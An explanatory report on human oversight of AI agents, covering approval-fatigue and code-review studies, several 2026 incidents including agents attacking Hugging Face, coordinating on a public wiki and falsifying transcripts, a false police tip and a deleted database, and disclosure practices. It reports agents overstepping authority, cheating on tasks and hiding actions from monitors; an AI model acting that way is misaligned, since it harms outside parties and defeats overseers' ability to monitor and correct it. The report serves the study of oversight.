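Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people check less carefully as requests pile up. But fatigue can't be the main reason the overall refusal rate was low, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

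The testers worked in an environment where none of their own code was at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to support replacing permission requests with the classifier. Anthropic didn't report in the announcement how many safe commands the classifier wrongly blocked. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but the gap is very large, and these problems may not explain all of it.

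Suppose, using invented numbers, that the airline's agent takes 400 actions a day, that 1% of them are harmful, and that a supervisor spends 30 seconds reviewing each action. The review takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. A supervisor who detects 95% of the four daily harmful actions misses one every five days, and a supervisor who detects 50% misses two a day. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the airline would pay for more than three hours of work a day to stop about one harmful action every two days. With ten such agents, the review would take over 33 hours a day, so the airline would need several full-time supervisors or much quicker reviews.

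### Reviewing finished work

A reviewer of finished work can see how the separate actions fit together. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

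Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review catches more.

Skill in Python mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones.

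An employer would find it hard to tell from the outside who was checking properly. Participants wore smart glasses and a watch, but neither their eye movements nor their heart measurements reliably separated the tasks where they fixed the defect from those where they missed it. Apart from time, the clearest behavioural sign of a fix was not typing, perhaps because participants were reading. They spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they missed it, so an airline would be wrong to judge its supervisors by how much they clicked.

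Records from real software projects suggest that scrutiny also declines over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The agents' changes didn't get smaller over that time, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

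These findings could mean that reviewers grew used to agents and looked less closely, or that they learned, correctly, that the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation because comments declined most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most, but better code would also need fewer comments. They had no direct measure of code quality and say they can't rule out the second explanation.

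Reviewers often rely on the agent to check its work, but it may not have done so. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real sessions between one developer and GitHub Copilot's coding agent, recorded over about five months. They divided the sessions into episodes, each lasting from one human request to the next, and found 893 in which the agent changed code. They estimate that 23.4% of these (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without any check after the last change. Of the 322 to-do list items that the agent marked as completed after making edits, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edits and the mark.

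The estimate depends on what counts as a check. The first version of the researchers' classification program classed 42.1% of episodes as unverified. The share fell to 25.1% after they revised the program to recognise less formal checks, such as running the changed program or opening it in a browser, and correcting for known errors gave the final figure. Even then, a check counted if it ran, whether or not the code passed. But the developer may also have tested code by hand outside the agent, which the logs would not show. The study covered one developer and one product, so it shows that the problem exists and can be large, but not how common it is.

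*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes developers who treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. This habit makes the problem worse. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, every silent defect passed the supplied checks.

### What users do when they can choose

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber earlier reported a rate of 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In the airline example, where 1% of actions are harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve the other 99%.

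Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to make these decisions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off altogether. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so a request every few minutes would add up to hundreds a week.

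People hand over more decisions to agents as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between a person's messages. Anthropic infers that experienced users have changed how they supervise. A new user who approves each action in advance has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and requiring a person to approve every action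 would slow work without necessarily making it safer. This bears on legal duties of human oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the European Union's version of those duties ill-suited to autonomous agents.

This is a reasonable account of how a skilled person might use limited attention. A programmer who ignores routine commands has more time to notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem. But a higher interruption rate doesn't show that users stop harmful actions more often. In a large sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusual, and may have worked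 this way from the start.

Frequent users of agents caught no more silent defects than occasional users, which counts against the more optimistic version of this view. But the study had only 36 participants, and because they reviewed finished code, it didn't test their ability to interrupt an agent at the right moment.

People also have to be watching an agent to interrupt it. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one of 12 regular AI users described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Few people will watch an agent through its longest turns. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but by early 2026 one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

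Late supervision works unusually well for software because programmers can test and review code before they release it. But a seat cancellation has to be checked before it goes through, because another passenger may take the seat within seconds.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often and only about risky actions. The fall in detection after 50 requests supports this. So does the fact that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, and participants in the study by He and colleagues readily trusted plans that were wrong. Asking less often gives people time to check properly, but it wouldn't be enough on its own, since testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even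 when they were fresh.

An agent can also make fewer requests by asking for help only when it is stuck. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) cites CowPilot, a web agent that performed better when it asked people for help with steps it was stuck on. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a study in which real users and an agent did better together. These results are about completing tasks, not preventing harm. Being stuck is a sign that something is wrong, but an agent may have no such sign before it makes a harmful mistake, such as cancelling the seats of a father and son with the same name.

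In batch review, a supervisor looks at many completed actions together. None of the experiments compared this directly with approving actions one by one. Programmers caught 39% of silent defects in finished code, compared with the testers' 13.6% for single commands, but the tasks, participants and incentives differed too much for a fair comparison. Reviews of code changes are also a kind of batch review, and in those, approval rose and comments declined over time. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect the work after a long run of approvals. Both are easy to try, but they didn't test either.

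Explaining an AI system's output reduced over-reliance in some settings but not consistently, and sometimes gave people a false sense that they understood it, according to earlier research cited by He and colleagues. Direct evidence of failure appears to work better, since participants in the programming experiment readily noticed defects when a check failed. Khan and K S propose checking the logs for each task an agent reports as complete and marking the task verified, unverified or contested. They plan to test whether this helps developers reject false reports of completion.

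Seeing a visible failure may not keep people alert for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain because those 11 cases came from six people and some tasks were much harder than others.

The evidence for giving people feedback on their own mistakes is more encouraging. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the rise, since the study had no comparison group without feedback. An airline could use the same method by adding harmless fake errors to its supervisors' queue and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. This would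 also measure each supervisor's detection rate, much as Wang and Qi want for an AI judge.

AI assistance is the remedy with the largest measured effect, but in Anthropic's experiment the classifier replaced the reviewer instead of assisting one. A person who sees that an AI system has already approved an action may check it less carefully, as automation bias would predict. The classifier also makes mistakes. It missed 12% of the synthetic examples that the safety company Apollo Research used to try to get past it, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

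Someone also has to check an AI overseer, as with automated gates. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, warn that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Few of them could check thousands of a classifier's decisions, but they could regularly test it with planted errors, as researchers have tested people.

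### Reviewing an agent's changes to itself

Experimenters plant the bad actions themselves, so they can count how many of them participants miss and compare conditions. But participants work for a few hours at most on tasks that don't matter to them, and they see far more errors than they would at work. Usage records cover months of real work but rarely show which approvals were mistakes, so Yu and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers had become careless or agents had improved.

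To connect usage with harm, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is closer to what an employer wants to know, but users chose their own mode, possibly for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

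None of these experiments or records covers people reviewing an agent's changes to itself. Code review comes closest, but it may be easier because a programmer can run the code and compare the result with written requirements. The airline's supervisor has no such requirements for checking the line about duplicate bookings, and may never see the booking it harms. Researchers could study this with existing methods by mixing a few harmful lines into a month of ordinary edits and counting how many of the harmful lines supervisors reject.

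## What incident investigations show

Unlike a researcher who plants a dangerous command, investigators of a real incident have to use whatever records survive to work out when the command appeared and what it would have done. Four incidents from 2026 have become public in enough detail to compare what authority the agents had, what record existed, who noticed and how soon, whom the company told, and what consequences followed.

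The largest incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a software service they shared, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These agents took login credentials, some private data and program code between 11 and 13 July.

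Many of these agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. They soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they wrongly inferred that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing because the scorer did not check their methods.

Since late May, other OpenAI agents had been leaving messages on DseWiki, a public but largely dormant German wiki for programmers. They made more than 15,000 edits and shared tips on cheating at their tasks and hiding their behaviour from monitors. Nolan (2026) reported this in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, based on an investigation by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers.

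In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

The remaining incident occurred in April, when a single coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a public post.

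### Authority on paper and in practice

The ExploitGym agents' instructions authorized them to use only one flaw in one program, but they could reach much further because they all installed software through a shared service connected to the internet. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from helping with cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

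PocketOS had a similar but simpler gap. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job when it found an access token created for another purpose. The token had permission to delete data, so the hosting company's system carried out the deletion.

Sometimes the agent had wrong information about its situation. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had searched its records for cases in which models under test reached the open internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected. In separate cases, Claude attacked a real company's website and uploaded a malicious software package. Anthropic points out that Claude did not leave its assigned exercise, work with other agents or hide evidence. But the false description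 of the environment was not the whole cause. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked the target after Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also accepted permission from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent that recognised an action was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. An investigator would find no authorisation for the attack except a message from another agent. A few agents refused to take part, but METR found that over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

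### Who noticed, and how late

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team sees both, but leaders of incident response do not learn what they mean |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity | Staff trace it to ExploitGym, and those on call advise that the test need not stop |
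| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down the shared service | Staff find that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it and resume testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stops the test, finds the connection and informs Hugging Face |

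Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and, according to METR, had cut the agents off by 13 July. OpenAI finally acted after an alert about agents that were by then breaking into its own systems. This was nearly eight weeks after the internal team first saw agents using the message board.

The missed alert of 27 June resembles the airline shift supervisor's problem. Someone on call received a warning, investigated it, correctly identified the source and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI attributes the failure to its process for passing warnings on, not to that person. It has begun to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test or approve its restart. In June, somebody had to make the case for stopping. Now, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

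OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the software better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

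People outside the company noticed the activity on the wiki first. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting on 24 May, and a volunteer moderator was deleting their pages by 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and one of them warned the others about the deletions and pointed them to a backup page. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final flurry on 1 and 2 July. The moderator could see spam, and roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but a volunteer had no obvious way to find out who was responsible.

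The false police tip took about two months to surface. Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and a report in The Business Times, both from October 2026. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so nobody there had a reason to complain. PocketOS, by contrast, lost its live database, which a company notices almost at once. How quickly people noticed the mistake depended less on how closely they supervised the agent than on whether the mistake broke something they were using.

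### Reconstructing what happened

OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection by comparing records, and neither could have been sure of it from its own logs alone. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the theft. Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

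Finding out what the agents had done in between was much harder. OpenAI invited two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, working with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To test how complete the material was, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. The rest was missing partly because the agents' virtual computers had been reset.

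Because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, some agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the alterations it found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless they read a different log.

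Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, when one of them described how an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent-looking label, it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no outright lies but isn't confident it would have detected them.

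OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, nearly all about the agents: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The investigators could not assess the earlier events during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. METR also acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

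Nolan quotes two critics of these terms. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared them to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, said that groups like METR have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. In OpenAI's favour, it had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data, and it gave them far more transcripts the last time. METR also found OpenAI's staff forthcoming.

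The investigation produced the best public account of what the agents did. Its exclusions matter more for accountability than its shortage of time. Bovens's definition requires the actor to explain its own conduct, which here includes leaving the test running on 27 June and restarting it on 7 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of those decisions. That account is fairly candid and provides much of the evidence against the company.

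### Whom the companies told

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it found the connection, and told the public the next day. But it confirmed the wiki activity only after Reuters published the Nightingale researchers' findings on 4 September, about nine weeks after the agents' last edits. The researchers had uncovered the activity in late August. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. The Nightingale researchers infer that it learned in June, because the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses connected with OpenAI.

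OpenAI says it had put the two events in different categories. According to SiliconANGLE, it treated the break-in as a security incident, which has an established process for response and disclosure. It saw the wiki incident as another case of misalignment, in which a model fails to do what people intended, and it had already described similar behaviour in its research. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes its admission that "our misalignment disclosure practices need to expand". The distinction has some logic, since the agents stole credentials at Hugging Face but wrote on wiki pages that anyone may edit, though the category would hardly have mattered to the person cleaning up the wiki.

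The public kept learning more about OpenAI's agents. In late July, the company said it had no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). A month later, its technical report described message boards going back to May and a different internal model that had also broken into its systems. The wiki became public in September, and within days Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of agents on twelve more websites. An investigation can widen for innocent reasons, and the July statement may have reflected what OpenAI knew at the time. However, outsiders found the wiki and the twelve other sites, and could do so only because those agents had posted in public.

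Anthropic disclosed its website incidents itself and says it notified everyone affected by the earlier tests. The complaint from Philadelphia was about the delay.

### What followed

The companies have imposed most of the consequences so far on themselves. OpenAI paused some of the training of its newest models, locked away the research model behind most of the attack, and in August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It describes the cost and delay to its research as significant. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the October findings. It had earlier introduced software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The disruption at PocketOS fell on the company and its customers, although the hosting company, Railway, later recovered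 the data.

Politicians had little power to make OpenAI answer their questions. After the break-in, two members of Congress wrote to ask whether the company knew of similar cases, and one later said that it had refused to reply. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked the company when it had learned about the wiki, whether it had withheld information from the outside investigators, and when it had informed its board's safety committee.

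On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from those the state considers dangerous. The state is also seeking civil penalties, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its published reports and said it would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

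OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but the suit is the only one of these proceedings in which an outsider can both demand an explanation and impose a consequence. A court can also order OpenAI to produce documents and witnesses about the decisions that METR was not allowed to examine.

### Rogue agents or answerable companies

Blumenthal's letter calls the agents "rogue", as did much of the press. There is good evidence that the word fits. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead. OpenAI itself refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

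Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that taking many actions, about 17,600 in the recovered records, doesn't make the agents rogue. He wants to separate what the models did from what the system around them allowed. Bonta blames the company more directly. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes him calling the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI describes it as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

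OpenAI found that conditions strongly affected the agents' behavior. Despite many attempts, models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. It found that such break-ins could be more than a hundred times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness.

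OpenAI can reasonably defend some of these conditions. It can't learn a model's full abilities while filters are blocking them, and it needs to know them to decide which safeguards a public release requires. The agents also got out through flaws that nobody had known about. This defence is much weaker for July than for May, because when testing resumed on 7 July, people at OpenAI had already seen agents sending each other messages, reaching the internet and taking control of the shared service. Leaders had not put these facts together, which is a common failure when many people share responsibility, but the company was responsible for making sure that somebody did.

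The two readings are compatible because they answer different questions. The agents chose the target and the methods without direction. OpenAI decided what they could reach, how long they could continue and who was watching, and it can answer for those decisions. The same goes for PocketOS, where responsibility is divided among whoever stored the token, the companies that supplied the agent and its model, and a hosting company whose system would delete a database and its backups on one instruction. The contrite written explanation that the agent gave at Crane's request drew a lot of attention, but it does not relieve any of them of responsibility.

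### How much was self-modification

In the PocketOS deletion, an agent with too much access made one destructive mistake. The incident involved no self-modification. The agents in Anthropic's website incidents had live internet access, and in most cases they worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Nothing published about those incidents suggests self-modification either.

In the wiki incident, agents left notes on public pages that other agents could find and use, so what one agent had learned outlasted its task. There is no public evidence that any of the agents changed their own models or instructions.

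Hugging Face is the only one of the four with elements of self-modification, though not the kind that the airline has to worry about. Some agents there altered the software that carried out their commands, which is part of the harness, to falsify their transcripts, but agents did not rewrite their standing instructions. OpenAI later reported, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that on 19 July five agents had also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Those changes affected the test and not the agents, but an agent that can edit its own test controls something that an admission gate depends on.

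Training also changed the research model in a way that fits the broad definition, in which an automated process updates an agent using its records. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, became more common during one of the model's training runs. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, so training reinforced it. When staff rebuilt the shared service in early July, they wiped the message board without knowing its significance. The model had been trained while that board existed, and by 8 July its agents had made another. This looks like a large-scale case of what Tallam calls the ratchet problem, because rebuilding the service did not remove the learned habit from the model's weights. On 19 July, agents built on a different model also found keys and code that agents had left behind from the earlier attack, and used them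 to regain control.

### What case reports can establish

A good case report can show where accountability failed, which differed from one incident to the next. At Hugging Face, there were warnings in time, but they did not reach anyone who both understood them and could stop the test. With the wiki, the company apparently stopped the agents but told the public nothing until others had found out. Anthropic took two months to report the false police tip. At PocketOS, people quickly noticed and explained the failure, but the fault lay in permissions granted long before. More human approvals might have saved the PocketOS database, but they would not have led the company in the wiki case to inform the public sooner.

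Case reports are a poor guide to how common such failures are, because the incidents that become public are unlikely to be a representative sample. An incident becomes public if it harms someone who complains, if outsiders happen to find traces, or if a company decides to publish. Bonta said that the attack was one of 80 known incidents involving loss of control, while Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports the allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment. Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian's coverage did not explain what the 80 were. Nobody can turn that figure into a rate without knowing how serious the incidents were and how many tests OpenAI ran in the same period.

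Even where a total exists, the rate depends on what one counts. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but nearly all of those already active on the board joined the attack. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four cases of models reaching the open internet. That ratio may understate the risk, because most of the transcripts presumably came from work in which models had no way to reach the open internet, and a search finds only what it has been set up to recognise. Anthropic's October report then added incidents of a different type.

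After the break-in, The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. A log would also have to include harmless cases, such as a false tip that ended up in a spam folder, and record how many tasks the agents had attempted. Otherwise, a company that searches its records carefully and publishes its findings will look more dangerous than one that doesn't search at all.

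## What developers disclose and what outside assessors can check

An incident log helps only after something has gone wrong. Before the airline buys an agent, it wants to know how often the agent breaks rules and whether anyone has tested it after it changed itself. Developers know most of the answers. Outsiders can read what developers publish and test the finished products, and in a few cases developers have let assessors see their internal data.

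### Products on the market

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) covers 30 highly agentic and widely used products. It draws on public information and correspondence with developers to document each product's legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. The index covers a few popular agents thoroughly instead of many briefly, because the most widely used agents probably have the largest effects. It therefore leaves out new and small products. Even basic facts had been hard to find, such as who was developing the most influential agents and where people were using them.

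According to the index, most developers publish little about safety. A gap in an entry may mean that the developer tested its agent and kept the results private, or that it never tested the agent, and the airline can't tell which. An entry also describes the product as supplied. After three weeks of rewriting its own instructions, the airline's agent is not quite the same product, and the airline would have to test it again.

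Some outsiders run their own tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models do on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of program files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

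OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so a buyer needs the figure for the exact model and can't rely on the developer's name. The figures are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, and they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often an airline's agent would cheat. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scenarios are fair.

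Anyone who runs such a test also has to recognise cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes using an AI monitor to read the full record of a model's reasoning and actions and mark any step that goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. To estimate how many cases the monitor misses, institute staff compared its verdicts with examples of cheating that people had identified. They treat the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

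We can infer little about the July attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI's good result in December. Most of the agents in that attack ran on an unreleased research model with OpenAI's safety filters switched off, while Gray Swan tests models when they are released. This kind of testing mostly doesn't cover the models that companies use internally to build other models.

### How companies measure AI's part in their research

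Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase as in 2024. The amount per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 when models could work alone for longer. Claude writes much of this code, and the engineers direct and review it.

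Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. METR (2026) suggested three possible reasons in a July note. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, in which case eight times the code does at most four times as much. AI may speed people up more than twentyfold on minor programs that nobody would have written before and that are worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers may also enjoy having AI write code that adds nothing to their research.

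The figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code, which matters more for oversight than productivity does. Engineers who no longer type code could use that time for review, but reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues approved more of the agents' changes over time and commented on fewer lines.

OpenAI describes its progress in terms of the work it can delegate, such as the tasks it gives its "automated research intern". This gives some idea of what the system can do, but not of how much of OpenAI's research it does.

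Companies also survey their staff about how much AI increases their productivity. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026, Anthropic researchers estimated that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median. For the later model Mythos, the average estimate was four times. Todd doubts the gains are this large because the surveys were informal, heavy AI users were more likely to respond, and an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the true increase was closer to 1.6 times.

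The answers also depend on the question. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported working three times as fast at the median, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times.

The obvious solution is to have developers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR has run such trials, but they are becoming harder to run reliably. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. These are probably the developers whom AI helps most, so without them the trials underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably measure how long tasks took when a developer ran several agents at once.

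### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR then tried instead to measure how fast the models were improving. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use.

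The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
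| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

An acceleration of 1.9 times means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make the recent acceleration look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and METR limits its conclusion to such tasks.

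Someone with only public information could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

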